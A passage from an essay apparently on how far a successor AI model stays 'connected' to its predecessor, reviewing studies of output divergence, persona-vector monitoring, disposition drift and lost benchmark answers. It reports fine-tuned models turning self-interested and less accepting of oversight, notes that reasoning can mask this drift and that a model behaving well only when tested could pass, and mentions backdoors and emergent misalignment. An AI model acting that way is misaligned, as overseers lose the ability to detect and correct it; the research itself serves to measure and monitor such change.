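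Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, measured the log probability that models assign to fixed replies in two collections of prompts and replies. When a developer fine-tuned SmolLM2, a small model, on one of the collections, the average log probability it assigned to replies rose by 108 in that collection and fell by 35 in the other.

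The measured divergence between two models' outputs depends on the wording of the prompts as well as their topic. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended strongly to answer "no", whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. A successor without this bias would seem to have changed its moral views, even if it had only stopped favoring a word. Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify them. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, so careful testing can separate a model's position from the form of the question.

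The usual reply to this objection is to state the distribution of prompts and treat the result as relative to it. Oyama and colleagues, for example, define their divergence as an average over a reference distribution of prompts. The divergence is then well defined, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Helm and colleagues argue that without some prior understanding of the models, no one can know which queries will best reveal the differences that matter. They made 50 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, half of them trained partly on questions about politics and government, and mapped them using either ten prompts relevant to that difference or ten chosen to be irrelevant to it.

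A sample of everyday use is a natural choice for measuring connectedness, but it gives little weight to rare situations that reveal character. A set of benchmarks has the same weakness. None of the 13 that Qiao and colleagues used is devoted to harmful requests, so their distances mostly measure differences in how models answer exam questions.

Another objection is that two models may agree on the tested prompts but differ on others. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) defines two services as equivalent only if their replies have the same distribution for every possible prompt, and nobody can test every prompt. The classifier with the hidden backdoor, for example, behaved almost normally unless the picture contained a black diamond.

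Changing a model for one task often alters its outputs on unrelated prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their statistical test detected the change more than half the time. Because fine-tuning usually alters all the weights, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explores detecting changes from the probabilities of a single token after one short prompt. But detecting a change is easier than estimating its size on untested prompts, and someone who plants a backdoor tries to keep it from affecting outputs on prompts without the trigger.

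If no prompt is more than κ times as common in actual use as in the test, the average divergence between the models' outputs in use is at most κ times the test average. With κ = 10, for example, a test average of 0.03 guarantees an average of at most 0.3 in use. If some prompts in use could never have appeared in the test, no finite κ exists and there is no such guarantee.

Qiao and colleagues prove a related result about two models that have both learned their training data well. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of replies, which is 0.2 in the three-token example. Averaged over prompts,

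TV(A, B) ≤ η + √(κ_A ε_A / 2) + √(κ_B ε_B / 2)

where η is the difference between the two models' training targets, ε is how far each model still falls short of its own target in nats, and κ compares use with training. With ε = 0.02 and κ = 1, each square root is 0.1. With κ = 100, each is 1, the highest value that total variation can take, and the bound guarantees nothing. Errors also accumulate over the hundreds of tokens in a long reply, so real values of ε are probably much larger than 0.02. The theorem explains how two models could come to behave alike, but it is unlikely to certify that any particular pair do.

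### A model's distance from itself

A language model that draws its tokens at random often gives different answers to the same question. In the three-token example, two draws from the old model differ 46% of the time, and two draws from the new model differ 62% of the time. A draw from the old model and a draw from the new one differ 57% of the time, less often than two draws from the new model do. A participant interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

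KL and JS divergence are zero between a distribution and itself, so they avoid this problem, but only when researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from replies. With one reply from each model, the estimated JS divergence is 0 if the replies match and 0.69 nats if they differ, and it averages 0.32 when the old model is compared with itself. Collecting more replies reduces the error. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which uses JS divergence to identify models from one-word answers, counts only questions with at least ten valid answers from each model. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends resampling the collected replies to measure the uncertainty of such an estimate.

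Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much two models' outputs vary by running each prompt 20 or 30 times. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so every run should give the same text. Nicholson divided the number of different answers by the number of runs, so a perfectly repeatable model would score 1/30, or about 0.03, over 30 runs.

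| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0, prompt slightly reworded | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Temperature 0.7, same prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o mini gave about seven different answers in 30 runs at a setting that should have produced one. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was different, and pairs of answers shared only about half their words. The study covers only two models, and its measure exaggerates differences in content because it counts any change of wording as a new answer.

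Much of the variation at temperature 0 probably comes from the hardware and software that run the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result, and with it which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other causes that don't change the weights, including different graphics chips, compiler optimizations and requests sent to misconfigured servers.

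Outputs can differ as much between providers of the same model as between different models. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the replies from 11 had a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights. By their measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the original, as was GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. If a successor is less than 0.03 from its predecessor, a user could notice a bigger change from switching providers than from switching models. Huang therefore treats the model version, the request settings and the test date as parts of what is measured.

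The measure that Gao and colleagues use corrects for a model's variation around itself. It is called the maximum mean discrepancy, and it compares similarity between the models with similarity within each:

MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

For whole replies, similarity is the number of positions at which two texts match. For the single tokens in the example, similarity is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so the divergence is 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.06. A model compared with itself scores zero on average, even if its replies vary widely. By this measure, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close together, while a preview version of GPT-4 was far from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

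The main distance in the 32-model study has no such correction. It is a pseudometric on the particular replies that Qiao and colleagues collected, and a second run of the same model would generally be some distance from the first. Their data limit how large this distance can be for one pair of models. The average distance between random draws from two distributions is never less than the mean of the average distances within each. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini are 6.8 apart, so if their replies were independent draws, their distances from themselves average no more than about 6.8. Other models may vary more. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their distances include this variation, but they could not subtract it with only one reply per prompt. An unknown part of each step between releases therefore comes from variation between runs of the same model.

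## Change in a model's dispositions

A measure of connectedness has to separate changes of character from changes of style. Lasting character traits are among Parfit's direct connections, and people tend to give moral traits the most weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person. Many measures of output would show a large change if a successor wrote shorter replies with fewer headings than its predecessor, even if its values were the same and it refused exactly the same requests. The same measures might show almost no difference if a successor closely copied its predecessor's style but flattered users whenever they showed it their own work.

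The measured distance between models also depends on the questions they are given. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with versions fine-tuned to show particular personality traits. On a personality questionnaire, the fine-tuned versions' activations were further from the original's in the deeper layers. On school-level math problems, the activations did not differ significantly.

A model's verdicts can also change while its values stay the same. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares models' moral judgments of the same stories in different languages. The models were more lenient in Chinese but ranked moral considerations by importance in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. So a successor that condemns fewer acts may have different values, or the same values and a higher threshold for condemning anything.

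### Scoring answers and reading activations

Researchers measure a model's dispositions either by asking it questions that reveal a trait and having a judge, usually another AI model, score the replies, or by reading the trait from its activations.

The second method uses persona vectors, each a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a typical way to compute one for altruism. Researchers prompt a model to answer the same questions both altruistically and selfishly, and a second model rates how altruistic each answer is, from 0 to 100. They keep the pairs in which the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the selfish one scores below 50. The persona vector is the average activation for the altruistic answers minus the average for the selfish ones.

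Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used directions of this kind to follow a model through fine-tuning. For each trait t they compute

d_t = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

where h̄⁺ is the average activation when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) tells the model to have the trait, and h̄⁻ the average when it tells the model to lack it. They take these directions from the original model once. They then run each later version k on 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction:

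Δs_t = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d_t

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the average activations are (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 1) for dishonest ones. The honesty direction is then (1, 0). If the average on neutral prompts moves from (2, 4) to (1, 9), the honesty reading falls by 1. The second neuron's rise of 5 doesn't affect this reading, although it accounts for nearly all of the Euclidean distance of 5.1.

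Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on several datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary math problems. They trained a predictor to estimate from the seven trait readings how often a fine-tuned version would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They called a version dangerous if it did so more than 6% of the time. On datasets the predictor had not seen, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones.

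| What the predictor used | Share of dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% |
| Length of the shift in activations | 24.0% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |
| Size of the change in weights | 50.2% |

The last figure fits the earlier findings about weight distance. However, the trait readings also shift after fine-tuning on harmless data. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on math problems shifted the readings in the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but less far. In a matched test on advice about extreme sports, safe advice shifted Llama's readings 72% as far as dangerous advice did.

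The readings work best within one lineage. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early in a model's pretraining could still steer the same model's behavior after all later training. A successor with a new architecture needs new directions, though, and its raw readings are on a different scale. The typical length of activations varied about 80-fold among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues used. A predictor they fitted to those models missed every dangerous version of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Refitting it on data from the Qwen model reduced the misses to 16%.

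Someone also has to choose which traits to measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) lists 53, including "resourceful" and "curious". A successor model could keep all seven traits that Nghiem and colleagues track and lose a dozen of the others.

### Emergent misalignment as a change of character

The hostile version of GPT-4o described earlier is a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The readings suggest a change of character rather than separate faults. Nghiem and colleagues found that a single combination of the seven readings accounted for 78.6% of their variation, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling as power-seeking rose.

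Beckmann and Butlin hold that the fine-tuning pushes the model into a coherent "evil" persona, one of many characters it can already adopt, which would help explain why even a rank-one adapter can have this effect. Others describe emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training. Both accounts imply that the successor has lost a trait. But if the hostile character was already latent in the old model, the successor inherited it and is more connected to its predecessor than its behavior suggests. Most people could play a cruel character convincingly, but we wouldn't usually count that ability as part of who they are, and we would say that someone who became cruel had changed.

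### An instrument that states its own error

Studies often report drift as a rise in the rate of misaligned answers, for instance from 0.4% to 0.9%. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell those two rates apart reliably, but some studies use only a handful of questions. Kaplan treats a test of dispositions like a laboratory scale, which one checks for consistent readings and against known weights before trusting it.

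The basic unit is a stem, a question meant to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model rewrites each stem in six ways so the result does not depend on a single wording. Answers to the six versions tend to agree, so Kaplan counts stems, not paraphrases, as independent evidence. Thirty stems test self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not require. Another thirty test whether it accepts oversight. A third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts each reply into categories, one of which counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

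In the null test, each model answers every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers is zero. On self-interest, the measured difference averaged 0.6 percentage points over 40 model setups, though a typical pair of samples differed by about 3. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 setups, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the judge, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

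To supply known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and answers. A share of the answers in each training set, called the dose, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. Kaplan compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers to isolate the effect of the harmful content.

Training on correct medical advice alone made Qwen, with its reasoning switched off, refuse 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the unmodified model did. Kaplan's comparison is designed to exclude this loss. A measure of connectedness needs to include it, even though the training was harmless, because connectedness holds between a successor and its actual predecessor, which here is the unmodified model.

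Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. For a result to count as significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For it to clear that line in 80% of repetitions, the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors away, so

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

For self-interest, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving it requires four times as many stems.

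When the test finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports how large an undetected drift could be. This bound is the largest absolute value in the 90% confidence interval. At a dose of 75% with reasoning on, Qwen's measured drift on self-interest was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, the measured drift was −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. This drift is also not significant, but the bound is 9.2 points. A claim that a successor has kept a disposition means little without such a bound.

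### Reasoning and measured drift

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the operator can turn this off. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned weights with reasoning on and off, and also read the model's activations with the code Nghiem and colleagues published.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
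| Drift on self-interest, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading (% of its full shift) | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers behaved like the one trained only on correct answers. But its internal reading had moved 71% of the way to that of the model trained only on harmful answers. With reasoning off, its answers had also moved 71% of the way (30.4 out of 42.9). Llama, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points when 75% of its training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.

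A little reasoning masked most of the change. At the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of it, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence. In that experiment, the drift was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The filler's effect is uncertain because it differed clearly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

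Kaplan checked the reasoning and found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies, so the model probably wasn't planning something selfish and then writing a respectable answer. A likelier explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. A ceiling explains part of the effect, since reasoning raised even the correct-advice model's aligned rate from 84% to 97%, which leaves less room for differences. But this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

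These results come from two small models, with a single training run at most doses. Kaplan cites an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-weight model trained entirely on harmful advice gave misaligned answers after reasoning. That agrees with Kaplan's result at the 100% dose, but nobody has tested whether reasoning hides the effects of intermediate doses in large models. Two judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test, so a model that deliberately behaves well when tested could pass.

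### Tendency or conduct

At the 75% dose, whether Qwen's character has changed depends on whether "character" means its underlying tendency or its conduct after reasoning. Parfit's examples don't settle which meaning to use. He wrote of a lasting trait expressed in different ways, which suggests that the trait lies behind the conduct, but his examples don't cover a trait that is never expressed.

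The argument for counting a change in tendency, even when restraint hides it, is that restraint can fail. If a man came out of an illness wanting to cheat everyone he dealt with, but talked himself out of it each time, his customers would notice nothing. He would still have changed, and he would probably say so himself. Qwen's restraint is more fragile, because an operator can remove it with one setting to save time and money. The internal readings also changed gradually as the dose rose, as one would expect if connectedness weakens by degrees, while the answers given after reasoning barely changed before the 90% dose.

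On the other hand, deliberation is part of character. We call people patient when they have learned to control a bad temper, and if someone has always thought before acting, what they do after thinking fairly represents their character. The internal readings also respond to much besides character. Training Qwen on correct advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward did, but did not make its behavior more self-interested. Two fine-tunes on the same data with different random seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Measuring connectedness by the readings alone would therefore show large losses in models whose behavior had hardly changed.

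The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the internal readings match the answers given without reasoning. A disposition can depend on circumstances, such as having to answer at once. On this view, Qwen at the 75% dose has kept its disposition to decline extra power when it deliberates but has lost much of it when it doesn't. Both are facts about its conduct, and the activations are useful evidence about untested circumstances. Similarly, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the values a model expresses as the joint result of its weights, prompt and reasoning.

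This still doesn't yield a single figure, because the same weights give a different drift depending on how often the model reasons. The drift is about 1 point if the model always reasons, about 16 if it reasons half the time, and 30 if it never does.

### Losses that an average hides

Kaplan's preliminary run measured seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score was 2.6 points lower for the fully harmful model than for the correct-advice model, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no reliable change. Self-interest, however, worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. If the seven dimensions count equally, two losses of that size lower the average by only about 5 points. With new questions, self-interest worsened by 12 points, a smaller but still clear change.

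Changes within a single trait can also cancel out. Suppose the old model gives the aligned answer to only the first 15 of 30 stems, and the new model gives it to only the other 15. Both score 50%, so the measured drift is zero, even though their answers differ on every stem. A better measure of connectedness would count the stems on which the answer changed and subtract the number that change when the same model answers twice.

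An alignment score also treats change in one direction as better, but change in either direction weakens connectedness. A successor that has stopped lying has lost one of its predecessor's traits, just as one that has started lying has. A drift of +10 points should therefore count as much as a drift of −10.

### Traits across released versions

Developers' releases differ in more ways than Kaplan's fine-tunes do. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested models from several companies in the same short scenes. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, a user begs for a backdated doctor's note. Of 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, and those released since mid-2025 gave in 23%.

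Parikh also recorded how each model held its position or gave in, using 17 categories that a person drew up from the transcripts and other models applied. Six categories differed by company in a way that release date did not explain. Anthropic's models name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer alternatives. Google's models cite their own nature or rules three times as often as the average. OpenAI's models warn less and name feelings less. A company's newer models therefore tend to be firmer than its older ones, but in a similar manner.

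Some traits change in opposite directions at different companies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often 25 models cooperated in strategic games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models, which became less cooperative over generations, and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, which became more cooperative. Model size explains some of this, because OpenAI's smallest models were among the least cooperative. Parikh similarly warns that release dates are correlated with differences in size, price tier and training.

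Version numbers are a rough guide to how much a model's dispositions have changed. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scores models on undesirable tendencies, such as deferring too readily to authority. Across four changes of major version, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Between point releases such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, about half the scores fell, as they would by chance. The scores therefore show no common direction, though individual scores may still have changed a good deal. *The Moving Target* audits three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on trust-related benchmarks and finds that neighboring generations differ well beyond what chance would produce.

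### Character and the system prompt

A system prompt can make a model blunt, servile or villainous without changing its weights. One might conclude that character belongs to the prompted conversation, and that a difference between two versions may come only from their instructions. The software around a model can also affect how it behaves. Parikh tested coding agents by having a user insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's program, and in all six when it ran in another.

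The usual way to tell whether two models have similar dispositions is to compare the whole pattern of their responses across many prompts, including prompts that tell them to play a villain. People also behave differently at a funeral and at a party, and we learn their character by seeing them at both.

Differences between versions can persist when the prompt changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares reviews of the same scientific papers by successive versions of Claude Opus and other models. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 favored accepting 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 only 12%. When a one-line system prompt replaced the long one, Opus 4.6 fell to 57%, while Opus 5.5 changed none of its ratings. Across all prompts, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 points, the gap between old and new versions stayed between 43 and 79 points,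 and the newer Opus was always the stricter reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea on a much larger scale. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios, and placed the answers in a ten-dimensional space of human values such as tradition, power and self-direction. They treat each model as a cloud of points with an average μ and a spread, since its answers vary. To compare two clouds they use the Wasserstein distance, which for bell-curve clouds is

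W₂² = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + (a term for the difference in spread)

For a model and its successor, the first part would measure how far their typical values differ, and the second would measure whether the successor expresses its values more or less consistently. The same calculation on survey data from about 95,000 people could provide a human comparison. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, so a successor at that distance from its predecessor would differ from it in values as much as the two most different countries differ from each other.

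Researchers who compare models across many prompts must still decide whether a developer's system prompt counts as part of the model. If a company replaces a model and writes a system prompt that makes the successor behave just as the old one did, users of the company's app meet the same character as before, but programmers who use the successor without that prompt meet a different one. The measured drift would be zero between the old and new versions of the app, but large between the two sets of weights when both are given the same prompts.

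## Overlap in what two models can do

Two models can get the same score on a test by answering different questions correctly. Suppose an old model and its successor each get 50 of 100 questions right. They may have solved the same 50, or the successor may have lost the ability to answer those 50 and learned to answer the others. To find out which abilities the successor has kept, we have to compare the two models' answers question by question.

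### One hundred questions

In a less extreme case, the old model gets 70 of 100 questions right, the new model gets 80 right, and both get the same 60 right. The old model alone then gets 10 right, the new model alone gets 20 right, and both get the remaining 10 wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
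| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A negative flip is a question that the old model answers correctly and the new model answers wrongly. There are 10 of them here. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model loses:

10 / 70 = 14.3%

The new model has kept the other 85.7%, its retention rate. The overlap of right answers divides the questions that both models get right by the questions that at least one gets right:

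60 / 90 = 0.67

Both figures depend on the models' accuracy. If the two models had nothing in common and the new one got a random 80% of all questions right, it would still get about 80% of the 70 that the old model got right. The flip rate would then be about 20%, the new model's error rate. The actual rate of 14.3% is only a little lower.

Cohen's kappa, which statisticians use to measure how far two raters agree, corrects for chance. The models have the same result on 70 questions, 60 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong. Two unrelated models with these scores would be expected to match on

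0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

of the questions. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21

Kappa is 1 if the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 if they match no more often than unrelated models would. The same pair of models scores 86% for retention, 0.67 for overlap and 0.21 for kappa. Of these measures, retention comes closest to measuring the share of an old model's connections that survive. But because kappa is low, most of this retention could be due to chance.

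### Score changes between releases

Developers usually publish only total scores, which limit the negative flip rate only loosely. If the older model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the newer one gets 80, both could be right on anywhere from 50 to 70 questions, so the negative flip rate could be anything from 0 to 29%.

Even total scores can change a lot from one model generation to the next. *The Moving Target*, the audit of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma mentioned earlier, used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety. It compared neighboring generations twice in each of the four families, which gives 40 transitions across the five benchmarks. The score changed by 8.0 points on average, up or down, whereas random variation in the answers alone would have produced a change of about 2.2 points. The newer model scored lower in 47.5% of the transitions.

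The largest fall was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen2 got 51.3% right and Qwen2.5 got 24.7%, so Qwen2.5 must have lost at least about half of Qwen2's right answers. Mistral's scores on the same test barely changed (50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0%), but between the second and third models it could have lost the right answers to anywhere from about 1% to 50% of the questions. The researchers did not keep the individual answers, so their data can't narrow this range. They also used small samples and, for four of the five benchmarks, non-standard versions, so the scores are not comparable with published ones.

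### Answers lost in five updates

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared individual answers across five updates within model families, all between open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They also tested a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but treated it as a boundary case because the newer model was much stronger.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are difficult multiple-choice exams. GSM8K and MATH test math, and the problems in MATH are harder. HumanEval and MBPP test the ability to write short programs, which the researchers check by running them. The table gives the negative flip rates in percent.

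| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

In 29 of these 30 cases the new model had the higher total score, but in all 30 it got some questions wrong that the old model had got right. The most striking case is Mistral on MATH, where version 0.3 failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved. Its accuracy still rose by 1.8 points, because it solved even more problems that version 0.2 had got wrong.

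Some of these losses reflect chance rather than lost ability. GPQA has four options per question, and the old models got only about 30% of the questions right. If a model picks at random whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 30% means that it can answer about 7% of the questions and gets another 23% right by luck. Most of the flips on GPQA therefore probably involve lucky guesses.

The figures for MMLU-Pro are more meaningful. Qwen3 got about 44% of those questions right, so an unrelated model with the same score would have missed 56% of the questions that Qwen2.5 got right. Qwen3 missed only 29% of them, so the two models have something in common beyond their level of ability, but that is still a large loss for one update.

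The test conditions may exaggerate how many answers a successor loses. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and Sheng and Lu turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode throughout. A successor might recover some of the lost answers if it could reason. Sheng and Lu also ran each model once per question, always taking the most probable token. This reduces random changes in the answers but may not eliminate them, since models vary a little even at that setting. They cite Cacioli, who argues for running each question several times, which would separate lasting changes from passing ones.

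### Which answers are lost

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict negative flips without knowing the right answers. They tried measures of a single model's uncertainty, such as the probability it gives to its own answer, and measures of how much the update had changed the model, including the KL divergence between the outputs and the drift in the final layer's representations. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that the new model kept, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

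No measure was best on every benchmark and update. The new model's confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, and was usually sufficient on GSM8K. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Measures based on likelihood and KL divergence helped most often on MATH and on programming, though not for every update. Representation drift gave the largest improvement for two updates on MATH and was close to useless on GSM8K. It could be computed for only three of the five updates because it requires layers of equal width. The programming samples were small, with only 10 to 17 flips per update on HumanEval, so those results are uncertain. Combining several cross-version measures rarely beat using the best one alone.

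MMLU-Pro is an apparent exception. Among questions that the old model got right, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities for the options predicted which ones the new model would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. This result is almost automatic, because a model that switches to another option must have shifted its probabilities, and if the old answer was right, every switch is a loss. When Sheng and Lu included the questions that the old model got wrong, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because some of the large shifts were now corrections. The divergence shows that an answer has changed but does not distinguish a lost ability from a gained one.

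On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the answers lost in an update were mostly ones the old model had been unsure of, and its confidence predicted the losses with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. For programming, this pattern was weak or absent. If confidence is a fair measure of how strong a belief is, the updates mainly broke weak connections on the multiple-choice questions.

A confidence-weighted flip rate would weight each of the old model's right answers by the probability the model gave it, so losing a confident answer would count more than losing an uncertain one. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the old model gave a probability of 0.95 to 50 of its right answers and 0.4 to the other 20, for a total weight of 55.5. If all 10 lost answers were among the uncertain ones, the weighted loss is 4 / 55.5, or 7%. If all 10 were among the confident ones, it is 9.5 / 55.5, or 17%. The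 unweighted rate is 10 / 70, or 14.3%, in both cases.

### What a successor keeps and what it adds

In the example, the new model keeps 86% of the old model's right answers, and 25% of its own right answers (20 of 80) are new. These two shares can vary separately. From the counts Sheng and Lu give for the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, we can calculate both shares and the overlap for each update.

| Update | Share of old right answers kept | Share of new model's right answers that are new | Overlap of right answers |
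|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 71% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 71% | 28% | 0.56 |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 72% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 73% | 42% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 75% | 49% | 0.44 |

Gemma 2 kept the largest share of its predecessor's right answers, yet it has the lowest overlap, because half of its own right answers are new. Llama 3.1 has the highest overlap mainly because it learned the least. Measuring connectedness by overlap would rank these updates in nearly the opposite order from measuring it by retention.

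Choosing a different symmetric distance doesn't help. Let S be the number of right answers that two models share, L the number lost and G the number gained. The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap, is

(L + G) / (S + L + G)

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a family of metrics that includes the Jaccard distance. Another member of the family replaces L + G with the larger of L and G. In the example, the Jaccard distance is 0.33 and this second distance is 0.25. But if nothing is lost, L is zero and every metric in the family equals G / (S + G). The successor described earlier, which keeps 1,000 answers and adds 9,000, therefore has a distance of 0.9 under all of them.

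The number of losses, L, avoids this because it is zero whenever the successor keeps everything, however much it adds. L isn't symmetric, so it is not a metric, but it obeys the triangle inequality. Any answer that the first model in a chain had and the last one lacks must have been lost at one of the steps, so the losses from first to last never exceed the sum of the losses along the way.

The negative flip rate has no such guarantee. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions right, the second keeps those and adds 900, and the third keeps the 900 but loses the original 100. The flip rate is 0% at the first step and 10% at the second, but 100% from the first model to the third. If strong connectedness were defined by a threshold on the flip rate, each model could be strongly connected to the next while the last had none of the first one's abilities. Parfit's distinction between connectedness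 and continuity allows this, so it is no reason to reject the rate. But small flip rates at each release are weak evidence of how much of the original model is left.

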